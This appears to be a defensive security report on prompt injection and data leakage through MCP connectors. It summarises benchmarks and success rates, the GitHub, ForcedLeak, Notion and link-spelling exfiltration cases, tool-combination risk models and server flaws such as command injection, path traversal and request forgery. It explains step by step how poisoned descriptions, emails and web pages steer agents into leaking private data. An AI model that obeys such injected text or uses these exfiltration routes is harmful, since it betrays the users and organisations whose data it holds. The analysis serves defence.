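*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks through poisoned tool descriptions worked on the models of the time, which a demonstration cannot show. Its 1,348 test cases drew on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools between them. Language models drafted the cases, and the researchers checked them all by hand. Each case paired a harmless user request with a poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned description in the model's instructions next to the server's genuine tools, made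 the request and recorded which calls the model proposed.

An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the genuine tools to carry out the malicious action. Averaged over 20 model settings, this happened 36.5% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate at 72.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 34.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it recognised an attack and declined in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text.

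The most effective design kept the user's task but changed one input, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Descriptions that used a related request to trigger a separate malicious call succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for a model to detect because the user wanted the call itself. A person checking the call would have the same difficulty, as the WhatsApp dialog shows.

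The 36.5% figure overstates the danger in that it counts proposed calls, which a real host might have blocked or checked with the user. It also understates the danger, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, which they considered less stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, and in an ordinary installation they could send data straight to the attacker's server.

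The study also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which the researchers attribute to their better instruction-following. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-8b, a small model from Alibaba. Its attack success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8% when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Size had a less consistent effect, and the larger Qwen3-14b had lower rates than Qwen3-8b in both modes.

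Wang and colleagues also took malicious texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, the texts succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. They explain that a tool result gets the model's attention because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and must specify when its instruction applies. Invariant Labs had the opposite difficulty, struggling to get the model to follow instructions in its WhatsApp message, which arrived as a tool result. It suggested that tool results are less prominent and that training gives them less weight.

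The two explanations conflict, but in both cases a text written for one position failed in the other. A vendor's good result against malicious emails is therefore weak evidence that its model will also resist poisoned descriptions.

These models are all old now, so the study is mainly useful as a record of how models behaved in the protocol's first year, before most developers had trained them against this kind of attack.

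### The same attacks in seven clients

The host around the model also makes a difference, because it can check descriptions before loading them, show the user what a call contains and refuse risky actions. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested this in November 2025 on seven applications that connect to MCP servers. They built four poisoned tools, designed to:

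- read sensitive files and pass their contents on in a hidden input
- run before every other tool and log what the user was doing
- show a link whose text concealed its real destination
- download a script from the internet and run it

The researchers rated an outcome unsafe if the attack ran to completion undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if something prevented it. Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe.

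| | Reading files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

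Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their results don't quite support this. Four of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had different outcomes, so the client clearly has some effect. But Cursor, which failed every test, ran several models under its default setting, so its failures could come from the client, the models or both. The study also reports only one verdict per combination, and a model that refuses once may comply on another try.

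Some of the verdicts are weak evidence about defences against injection. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not produce a link with hidden text. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script after an explicit instruction to do so, which does not show that they would follow a hidden one.

Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at all before loading them, and the other two checked them only in part. In several tests, the result was safe because the model refused to cooperate. A company that switches such a client to a cheaper model, or accepts an automatic change of model, may lose this protection without changing any security setting.

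It is less clear how often a company would come across a poisoned server. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, of which 5.5%, or about a hundred, showed tool poisoning. Poisoning is probably more common among open-source servers that anyone can publish than among those in a vendor's reviewed directory, and the figure may include servers whose developers used odd wording but meant no harm.

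### Success rates for models released in 2026

AI companies publish a report called a system card with each major model, covering its abilities and safety tests. Several cards from 2026 give success rates for prompt injection, and the attackers in these tests are stronger than those in tests from 2025. Wang and colleagues used fixed test cases, so each model received the same text however it responded, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure.

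VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, covering up to 200 attack attempts both in a restricted coding environment and against an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised the June card for Claude Fable 5 and gives the result for adaptive attacks on coding tasks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a separate test with malicious text in emails, web pages, files and tool responses.

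| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 model settings, 2025 | Poisoned tool descriptions, fixed texts | 36.5% on average | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with added safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
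| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Malicious text in material the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Attack success rates have fallen from about a third in 2025 to a few per cent or less in most later tests, even though the attackers have improved. The size of the fall is uncertain because each developer uses its own tasks and attacker. The best comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which faced the same kind of test, and the rate fell by a factor of five between them.

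More capable models are not always easier to attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. Anthropic also found that the smaller Sonnet 5 was more robust than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The models that did worst in 2025 were good at following instructions, and developers have since trained their successors to be more selective about which instructions they follow.

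The setting still matters a great deal. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding environment, but more than one in six first attempts did when it operated a screen. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for text in outside material was 3.77%, roughly 75 times its rate for direct attacks. The 3.77% is the most relevant figure for a company with a mailbox connector, because the material in that test included emails. OpenAI's other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had similar rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

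None of these later figures separates out poisoned tool descriptions, the subject of the 2025 study. Newer models have also appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A buyer should look up the figure for the exact model and setting it plans to use, and check what the attacker in the test could do.

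### What a success rate means for an organisation

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an organisation may receive many hostile messages. If each has the same chance *p* of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each of 500 messages has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 99.3%, and the company should expect five successes.

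| Success rate per message | 50 messages | 500 messages | 5,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

If a model becomes ten times as robust but attackers send ten times as many messages, the company's overall risk stays about the same. Email costs almost nothing to send, so attackers can offset much of the progress in the models by sending more of it.

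The number *n* should include only messages that the assistant reads. When the account manager runs `/prospect-research` on Harrow Freight, the mailbox search returns emails that mention the company, so the assistant doesn't read a hostile message that doesn't mention it. If the assistant reads one in ten of the 500 messages, the column for 50 applies, and the chance falls to 39.5%. Connecting more sources and giving the assistant more routine work both increase *n*.

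The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and near certainty long before the 200th. Reaching 78.6% actually took 200 attempts. Some of the situations in the test were apparently easy to exploit and others very hard, so a failed attempt suggested that the next would probably fail too.

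Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1% of attack texts work every time on a given model and the rest never do. An attacker picks one text at random and sends it to 500 employees who use that model. The average success rate is still 1% and the expected number of successes is still five. But the chance of any success is now only 1%, and if the text works, it works on all 500 employees.

Real attacks fall between these extremes. If some attack texts consistently work better than others, or some targets are consistently easier to attack, the formula tends to overstate the chance of at least one success for a given average success rate. Successes are also more likely to come in large groups. A company whose staff all use the same assistant with the same connectors should prepare for an attack that works on many of them at once, even if it considers one unlikely.

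An attacker who can see which texts fail will improve them, so the success rate may be much higher for the last hundred messages than for the first hundred. An attacker who emails a company usually gets little feedback unless the assistant replies automatically, but they can buy access to the same model and practise on it before sending anything.

A success in these tests means only that the model did what the injected text asked in a test environment. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. For the sales company to lose data, the account manager's token has to give access to something valuable, a connected tool has to be able to send it out, and the call has to go through without anyone stopping it. The company controls these conditions, whereas the vendor determines how often the model follows injected text and attackers determine how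 many hostile messages arrive.

Test attackers are also more skilled and persistent than most people who send hostile email. The published rates are therefore probably too high for mass-produced attacks, but they are probably about right or too low for an attacker who has chosen one company and has time to prepare.

### A compliance server that gives instructions

Suppose the sales company builds an internal compliance server with one tool, a policy check. The compliance department wants the assistant to check every action against company rules, so it writes in the tool's description that the model must always call the policy check before any other tool and pass it the user's request and the planned call.

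This description closely resembles the logging tool that Huang and colleagues used as an attack. Both claim priority over other servers' tools and collect what the user asked for. The policy check also has the three elements that Wang and colleagues recommend for an effective poisoned description: a condition, an action and a plausible reason. A scanner that looks for suspicious wording could reasonably flag it.

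Prompt injection comes from an untrusted source. A tool description written by the company is therefore not an injection, even if it matches one word for word, because the company is the operator and is entitled to set rules for its own assistant. But the model can't tell the two apart from the text alone, since an attacker can claim to write for the compliance department.

A client that resists the attack may therefore also ignore the compliance server. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Cursor followed the logging tool's claim to priority, while Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code did not. The company's policy check would presumably have run in Cursor, the least secure of the seven clients tested, but not in those four. As models get better at resisting injected text, they may also become less likely to follow a compliance server's instructions.

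The company could move the rule into its own instructions to the assistant (the system prompt). Models give these more weight than a tool description, and outsiders can't normally edit them. But the check would still depend on the model carrying it out, and instructions hidden in an email might cause the model to skip it.

A hook or a gateway is better for a check that must run every time, because it runs whether or not the model follows instructions. Tool descriptions on one server then don't need to include instructions about another server's tools, and the company can reject any that do without guessing the author's intentions. Descriptions could still include instructions for using tools on the same server together, for example that the model should find an account before updating its deals.

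The drawback of a gateway is that it has access to the call but not the conversation. It can block an email to an unknown address, but it can't check whether a search of the customer database fits what the account manager asked for. This is why the compliance department wanted the user's request. A hook inside the host may be able to supply the request, if the vendor lets hooks read it.

Whichever method the company chooses, a compliance server that receives every request is an attractive target for attackers. Someone who took it over could read what every employee asks their assistant. If the company had also told its assistants to trust the server's description, the intruder could use that description to give instructions to every assistant.

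## How connectors combine into risks that none has alone

Injected text can do harm only through the tools available to the model. Those tools often come from several connectors, each of which looks harmless in a review.

### The combination argument

Suppose a company connects its assistant to its customer database, a web reader and a chat channel that it shares with customers. The security team reviews each connector separately. The database connector can't send anything out, the web reader has no access to private data, and the chat connector only posts messages. All three pass, yet the set can leak customer data:

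1. The database connector puts private data in the model's context.
2. The web reader puts outsiders' text in the same context.
3. The chat connector can send text to people outside the company.
4. The model can copy anything in its context into a call to any tool.
5. The model sometimes follows instructions in outsiders' text.

Someone who publishes a web page may therefore be able to have customer records posted in the chat channel.

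Some safety properties carry over from single connectors to the whole set. If every server checks its tokens correctly, then so does the set. But "lacks at least one of the three parts" does not carry over, because the assistant has everything that any of its connectors has:

```
customer database = {private data}
web reader        = {outsiders' text}
chat channel      = {way out}

all together      = {private data, outsiders' text, way out}
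```

The argument shows that a leak is possible, not that one will happen. How often it happens depends mostly on step 5.

An assistant may use any combination of its tools while running, so Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a security check has to consider every combination. Ten tools form 1,023 combinations, and twenty form more than a million. A reviewer checking only for data leaks can instead answer three questions about each tool, or thirty for ten tools: whether it reads private data, whether it brings in outsiders' text, and whether it can send data out. The reviewer then checks whether the tools together do all three.

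### Lethal trifecta, toxic flows and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison gave the problem its best-known name, the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists its three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The term describes what an assistant can do and concerns data theft. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once.

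Invariant Labs, the research division of the security company Snyk, describes a "toxic flow" as a sequence of tool calls. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes a route that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then out of the system, in which no single step has to be malicious. The analysis maps the possible sequences and scores them by how trusted each source is and how sensitive the data is. Unlike the trifecta, it takes order into account. An assistant that sends its only message before reading anything private has all three of the trifecta's capabilities but can't leak the data that way. Toxic flows also include harms other than leaks, such as running malicious code.

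Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting a file.

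In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change state as "safe". An assistant that reads public comments and can post from the company's account has no private data to leak, but a stranger could still use it to publish a false announcement. Meta's team accepted the criticism and relabelled the diagram. The rule is best treated as a minimum, and Meta warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

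Software can check only part of each of these rules. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten forbidden combinations of capabilities in skills, but its version of the trifecta leaves out untrusted content because that is not a fixed capability of the code. A scanner can detect that a tool reads records, but someone who knows the business has to work out whether outsiders can write in them.

### The GitHub case

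GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then ran as follows:

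1. The attacker files an issue on the Pacman repository. It is worded as a request to give the project's author more recognition, and it directs the assistant to the author's other repositories.
2. The user asks the assistant, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The model reads the issue and opens the private repositories. The server allows this because it works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.
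4. The model writes what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the Pacman repository, where anyone can read it.

The pull request contained the names of private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". The demonstration showed that the route worked, but it gave no success rate and involved no real victim.

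Invariant Labs points out that the server code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone. The single broad grant of access was the easiest thing to change, since a token limited to the Pacman repository would have left the model nothing private to read. The researchers also propose limiting each session to one repository. This would have stopped the attack at step 3, but it would also prevent developers from comparing two of their own projects in the same session.

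In August 2025 GitHub introduced a partial safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). It would probably not have caught this leak, because a salary and a travel plan look like ordinary text. GitHub's server also has a read-only mode, which would have removed the tool for creating pull requests. About 17% of users enable it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

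Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* applies the term "lethal trifecta" to a case in which one connector supplied all three parts. Counting connectors can therefore mislead. A company has to check the combination of tools, including tools from the same server.

### Parasitic toolchains

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the three parts are. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public lists. They had a language model read the tool descriptions and, after a manual check, classed 5,666 tools as potentially risky. They then ran these tools in the code editor Cursor to see what they could actually do, which left 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools collected.

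| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outsiders' text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

A reviewer who examined the servers one at a time would have found the full set of capabilities in only two. Almost all the possible routes involve more than one server. The counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required outside accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

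The team then built ten chains from popular tools. Nine randomly combined tools from different servers, and one used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. In each test, the user made a routine request that led Cursor to read a page or email with hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful if private data reached the attacker's chosen destination. The team ran each chain ten times and let Cursor act without asking for approval.

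Zhao and colleagues emphasise that nine of the ten chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it by Gmail, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked combined web scraping, work plans and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers conclude that attacks work better when the tools are related, although one failed chain is weak evidence for this.

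Success rates for the web page, file and Gmail chain varied widely by model. The attack succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek R1, but in none of the 75 attempts against GPT-5 or the 75 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The client also had some effect. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in only 3 of 60 across the other four clients. The attackers used three styles of wording and didn't adapt them after a failure.

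A later test suggests that the best models have kept this advantage. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation because Anthropic had commissioned the test. The test also covered only programming, not office work with a mailbox and a customer database.

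In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous chains of tools within single servers. In their example, one tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a blocked command into a file and then have the first tool run that file, because the first tool checks only the command it receives, not the file's contents.

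Their software analysed 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved a chain of tools. The researchers tested 20 of the chain reports by hand and confirmed 19. When they then ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, the harmful effect never occurred. Twenty is a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence that a combination of tools can do damage that its final tool can't do alone.

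*MCPHunt* (2026) found that assistants connected to several servers moved data between them against policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases across five models. On part of the benchmark, how the data moved accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model. Adding instructions reduced the rate to as little as 0.3%, but the effect differed between models. Choosing a robust model therefore helps, as does changing which data can move between which tools.

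### What Pynt's 92% means

The most quoted figures on combined risk come from Pynt, a company that sells security software for the interfaces between programs. Pynt (2025) put the "exploitation risk" at 9% for one MCP server, 36% for two, more than 50% for three and 92% for ten. VentureBeat restated the last figure as "a 92% probability of exploitation", which sounds as if nearly every company with ten plugins will be attacked.

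Pynt examined 281 popular set-ups, which came from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks, according to Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*. The researchers called a set-up "high risk" if it both took in untrusted input and had a sensitive capability, a category that includes basic file operations. Pynt's publications also use "exploit risk" and "fully exploitable" for much the same thing.

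Pynt's published figures rise faster with the number of servers than independent risks would, because a server with only untrusted input and another with only a sensitive capability are high risk when combined. If each server had an independent 9% chance of being high risk, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%, for three servers and about 61% for ten.

*MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that Pynt didn't disclose its formula. A simple model, however, reproduces all five published figures. Suppose 13% of servers have only untrusted input, 72% have only a sensitive capability, 9% have both and 6% have neither. Then 78% lack untrusted input and 19% lack a sensitive capability. If a user picks *n* servers at random, the chance that the set includes both traits is:

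```
P(n) = 1 − 0.78^n − 0.19^n + 0.06^n
```

The match suggests that Pynt used this calculation or a similar one. But Pynt's description implies that the 9% with both traits are already counted in the 13% and the 72%. If so, the same method gives 33% for three servers and 75% for ten.

Pynt's definition also doesn't require a way to send data out. The last column below shows the chance that a random set of the servers Zhao and colleagues tested has all three parts of the trifecta, calculated using the same method.

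| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Pynt's method, if the groups overlap | All three parts, from Zhao and colleagues' counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% | 21% |

The figures depend heavily on the definition. None is a probability of attack, because they don't account for attackers, a period of time or how often a model follows injected text. Pynt demonstrated some attacks, including a crafted email that led an agent to run code, but these show only that particular set-ups were exploitable and don't establish that 92% of set-ups are.

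The calculations do support the more modest claim that the chance of having all the necessary parts rises quickly as a user adds servers. Even this claim assumes that users choose servers at random. A sales company that deliberately connects a mailbox and a customer database has all three parts from the start, so its risk by this measure is 100%.

### Paths through the sales plugin

The skill and the command in the sales plugin supply only instructions. The other three parts read data, bring in text or send something out. In this example, the company's website has an enquiry form that creates records in the customer database.

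| Part of the plugin | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-database connector | Accounts, notes and deals | Enquiries from the web form | None, unless outsiders can see the records |
| Mailbox connector | Correspondence and attachments | Any incoming email | Sending email |
| Web-research sub-agent | None | Any page it opens | Search queries and web addresses |

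The mailbox connector is dangerous on its own, because a stranger's email could lead the model to forward the sales director's payroll report. In total, there are three sources of outsiders' text, two stores of private data and two ways to send data out, which makes twelve dangerous paths. The table below follows six of them and shows what happens if the company removes a tool.

| Text from → data from → way out | All tools on | No sending of email | No web access |
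|---|---|---|---|
| Email → mailbox → email | Open | Closed | Open |
| Email → customer database → email | Open | Closed | Open |
| Email → customer database → web request | Open | Open | Closed |
| Enquiry form → customer database → web request | Open | Open | Closed |
| Web page → customer database → email | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Web page → mailbox → web request | Open | Open | Closed |

Removing the email-sending tool leaves six of the twelve paths open. Removing web access leaves four, because the web is both a source of text and a way for data to leave. The company would have to remove both to close all twelve. Paths through the web may be harder to exploit because they depend on what the main agent and the sub-agent pass to each other.

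Staff can easily overlook the enquiry form because they think of the customer database as internal. In September 2025 Willison described ForcedLeak, an attack in which researchers at Noma Security put instructions into Salesforce's web form for new sales leads. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI about the lead, its answer included an image whose web address contained other leads' email addresses. Loading the image sent those addresses to the researchers' server. Salesforce had a list of trusted domains for images, but one domain on it had expired, and the researchers had registered it. Salesforce has since fixed the problem.

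### When every connector is read-only

The sales company might decide to keep only tools labelled read-only. It would lose the tools for sending mail and updating deals, but web research would remain. In MCP, the label `readOnlyHint` means that a tool doesn't modify its environment. A web search meets this definition, although every search sends a query to someone else's computer:

```
search_web(query="Harrow Freight news")
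search_web(query="Harrow Freight contract 48,000 ends March")
```

Neither call changes anything, but the second discloses the contract's value and end date to the search provider. An attacker receives them only if the request reaches a machine that the attacker controls. This was possible in Notion, a workspace product whose search tool also accepted web addresses. Willison describes how the researcher Abi Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF in September 2025. The instructions led Notion's agent to add customers' names and revenue figures to an address on Raghuram's site and then "search" for that address.

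Blocking addresses that the model composes itself closes this route but may leave others open. Claude's tool for fetching web pages accepted addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. The model spelled out the user's name by following one link per letter, and the site recorded its choices. A ten-letter name takes ten requests. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

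A tool that can send messages only to its own user can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described how images in those emails could carry data to an attacker when the user opened the message.

Another MCP label, `openWorldHint`, indicates that a tool deals with outside entities. This is closer to what the company needs to know, but the protocol's maintainers warn that a server can attach false labels and that network controls or sandboxing should be used to prevent leaks. In March 2026 they were discussing five proposals for new labels. Some would mark tools that read private data, encounter untrusted content or could send data out, so that a host could recognise when a session has all three.

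The company can also change the order of the work. Meta allows an agent to start with web access and no private data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with external communication turned off. For `/prospect-research`, the sub-agent would finish its web searches before the assistant opened the customer database or the mailbox. The host would then block further web requests, and the account manager would send the finished email herself. A malicious web page could still distort the briefing, but the model would have no way to send private data out. However, if an old email mentions a merger, the assistant can't look it up online without starting a new session.

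### Whether unused combinations matter

Counting all 1,023 combinations of ten tools exaggerates the danger, because most of them have no sensible use. An account manager, for example, will probably never ask the assistant to combine a currency converter with the payroll report. The failed chain with the music collection supports this objection, because the model didn't combine unrelated tools even when the injected text contained instructions to do so.

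The risk depends on which tools the model can call during the session, because the attacker chooses the combination and the user need not have used those tools together before. In the GitHub case, the user only wanted to see the open issues on a public project. Zhao and colleagues picked the tools for nine of their chains at random, and eight of those nine worked at least once.

Some dangerous combinations are also common. Model Context Protocol states that users "routinely combine tools from several servers in one session", although it gives no figures. The sales plugin is designed for tasks such as reading a customer's email, looking up the account and sending a reply, which together use all three parts of the trifecta.

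The objection is therefore a good reason to treat some combinations as more urgent than others, but not to leave unused connectors switched on. If the account managers never need the currency converter during prospect research, the company loses nothing by disconnecting it for that task.

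## Security flaws in the servers behind connectors

Disconnecting an unused connector also removes the software behind it, which may have its own security flaws. Suppose a customer emails the account manager a contract, and she asks the assistant to convert it to a PDF. The model passes the file's name to the right tool. If the server mishandles certain characters in file names, the name alone can make the server run a command that the sender chose. Even a model that never fell for prompt injection would make the same call, because the attack doesn't need the model to follow a hidden instruction.

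An attacker who can reach an MCP server over a network can send it harmful requests directly, without going through a model, because the server responds to any program that uses the protocol. Prompt injection can also deliver the harmful input, but fixing the flaw in the server stops the attack either way.

### Four common flaws

Many MCP servers are thin layers over existing programs. In command injection, the server builds a command from a caller's input, and part of that input works as a command or an option. A PDF tool might start a program called `make-pdf` in either of these ways:

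```
unsafe:  run_in_shell("make-pdf " + file_name)
safer:   run(["make-pdf", "--", file_name])
```

The unsafe version gives the operating system's command interpreter a single piece of text, and certain characters in that text can start a new command. The safer version passes the name as a separate value, and the two dashes mark the end of the options for many programs.

Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to software, had a flaw listed as CVE-2025-68144 in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) explains that the server passed callers' values straight to Git, which could read them as command-line options. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2025.12.17.

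Path traversal lets a caller reach files outside the folder that a server is supposed to use. The same Git server had a setting that restricted it to one repository, but it didn't properly check whether the path in each call stayed inside that repository (CVE-2025-68145). A path can start in the permitted folder and then lead back out, so the server has to work out the real destination before it checks whether the path is allowed.

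Server-side request forgery is an attack that makes a server send a web request to an address the attacker chose. A server inside a company or a cloud account can often reach systems that outsiders can't. A common target is the metadata service, an internal address where cloud machines can obtain temporary access keys.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tried this on a live document-processing server. The response took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address, which Padilla treats as confirmation that the server could reach the metadata service. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed attempt could also take that long, and Padilla retrieved no keys.

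A server without authentication runs its tools for anyone who can reach it, so the caller doesn't have to trick the software. Across 640 live servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without asking for a credential. The count is based on the tools' names and descriptions, so it may include some that run only in an isolated test environment.

### Local and remote servers

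A flaw in a local server exposes whatever the employee can open. If the PDF tool runs on the account manager's computer, an injected command can read her documents and any access keys stored there. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on long-lived ones, such as API keys.

A remote server has the rights of the account it runs under on the provider's machines. A flaw in the server may not affect the account manager's computer, but it can expose the records and stored tokens of every customer who uses the service.

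| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Rights it runs with | The employee's | Those of the provider's service |
| Who can send it requests | The host, and sometimes web pages or nearby computers | Anyone who can reach its address, unless it requires a sign-in |
| What a serious flaw exposes | One employee's files, keys and programs | Possibly the data of many customers |
| Who has to install the fix | The company, on every computer | The provider, once |

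A local server that exchanges messages with the host through STDIO, the standard input and output of a program, has no network address. Other local servers accept web requests, which a malicious page in the employee's browser may be able to send. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the page's domain name first points to the attacker's machine and then to the employee's own computer, but the browser still treats both as the same site. The official TypeScript development kit left its protection against this attack switched off until version 1.24.0 (CVE-2025-66414).

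The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), require servers that use web requests to check which site a request came from, and recommend that local servers accept connections only from the computer they run on. A June 2025 Backslash Security study of 7,000 servers found hundreds that anyone on the same local network could call, as Muncaster reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026).

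MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, had one of the best-known flaws of this type, CVE-2025-49596. Versions before 0.14.1 did not check who was sending requests to the component that starts local servers, so a malicious page open in a developer's browser could run commands on their computer. Companies that build their own connectors will probably have developers who install Inspector, but a company that only uses finished connectors may never install it.

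### Request forgery at Google, JPMorgan and elsewhere

In May 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code would all make the same mistake with web addresses. By October, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), five organisations had fixed request-forgery flaws that Mohiuddin had reported: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

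Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects assistants to databases, didn't check the network addresses it contacted and had no strict rule for redirects. A crafted input could therefore direct its requests to internal systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, is rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of permitted and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding.

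JPMorgan's documentation-search server had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked the address against a list of approved domains. The other fetched any address the caller supplied, so a reviewer who tested only the first tool would have missed the flaw. JPMorgan's developers had apparently introduced it themselves, because the Amazon Web Services project they adapted never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

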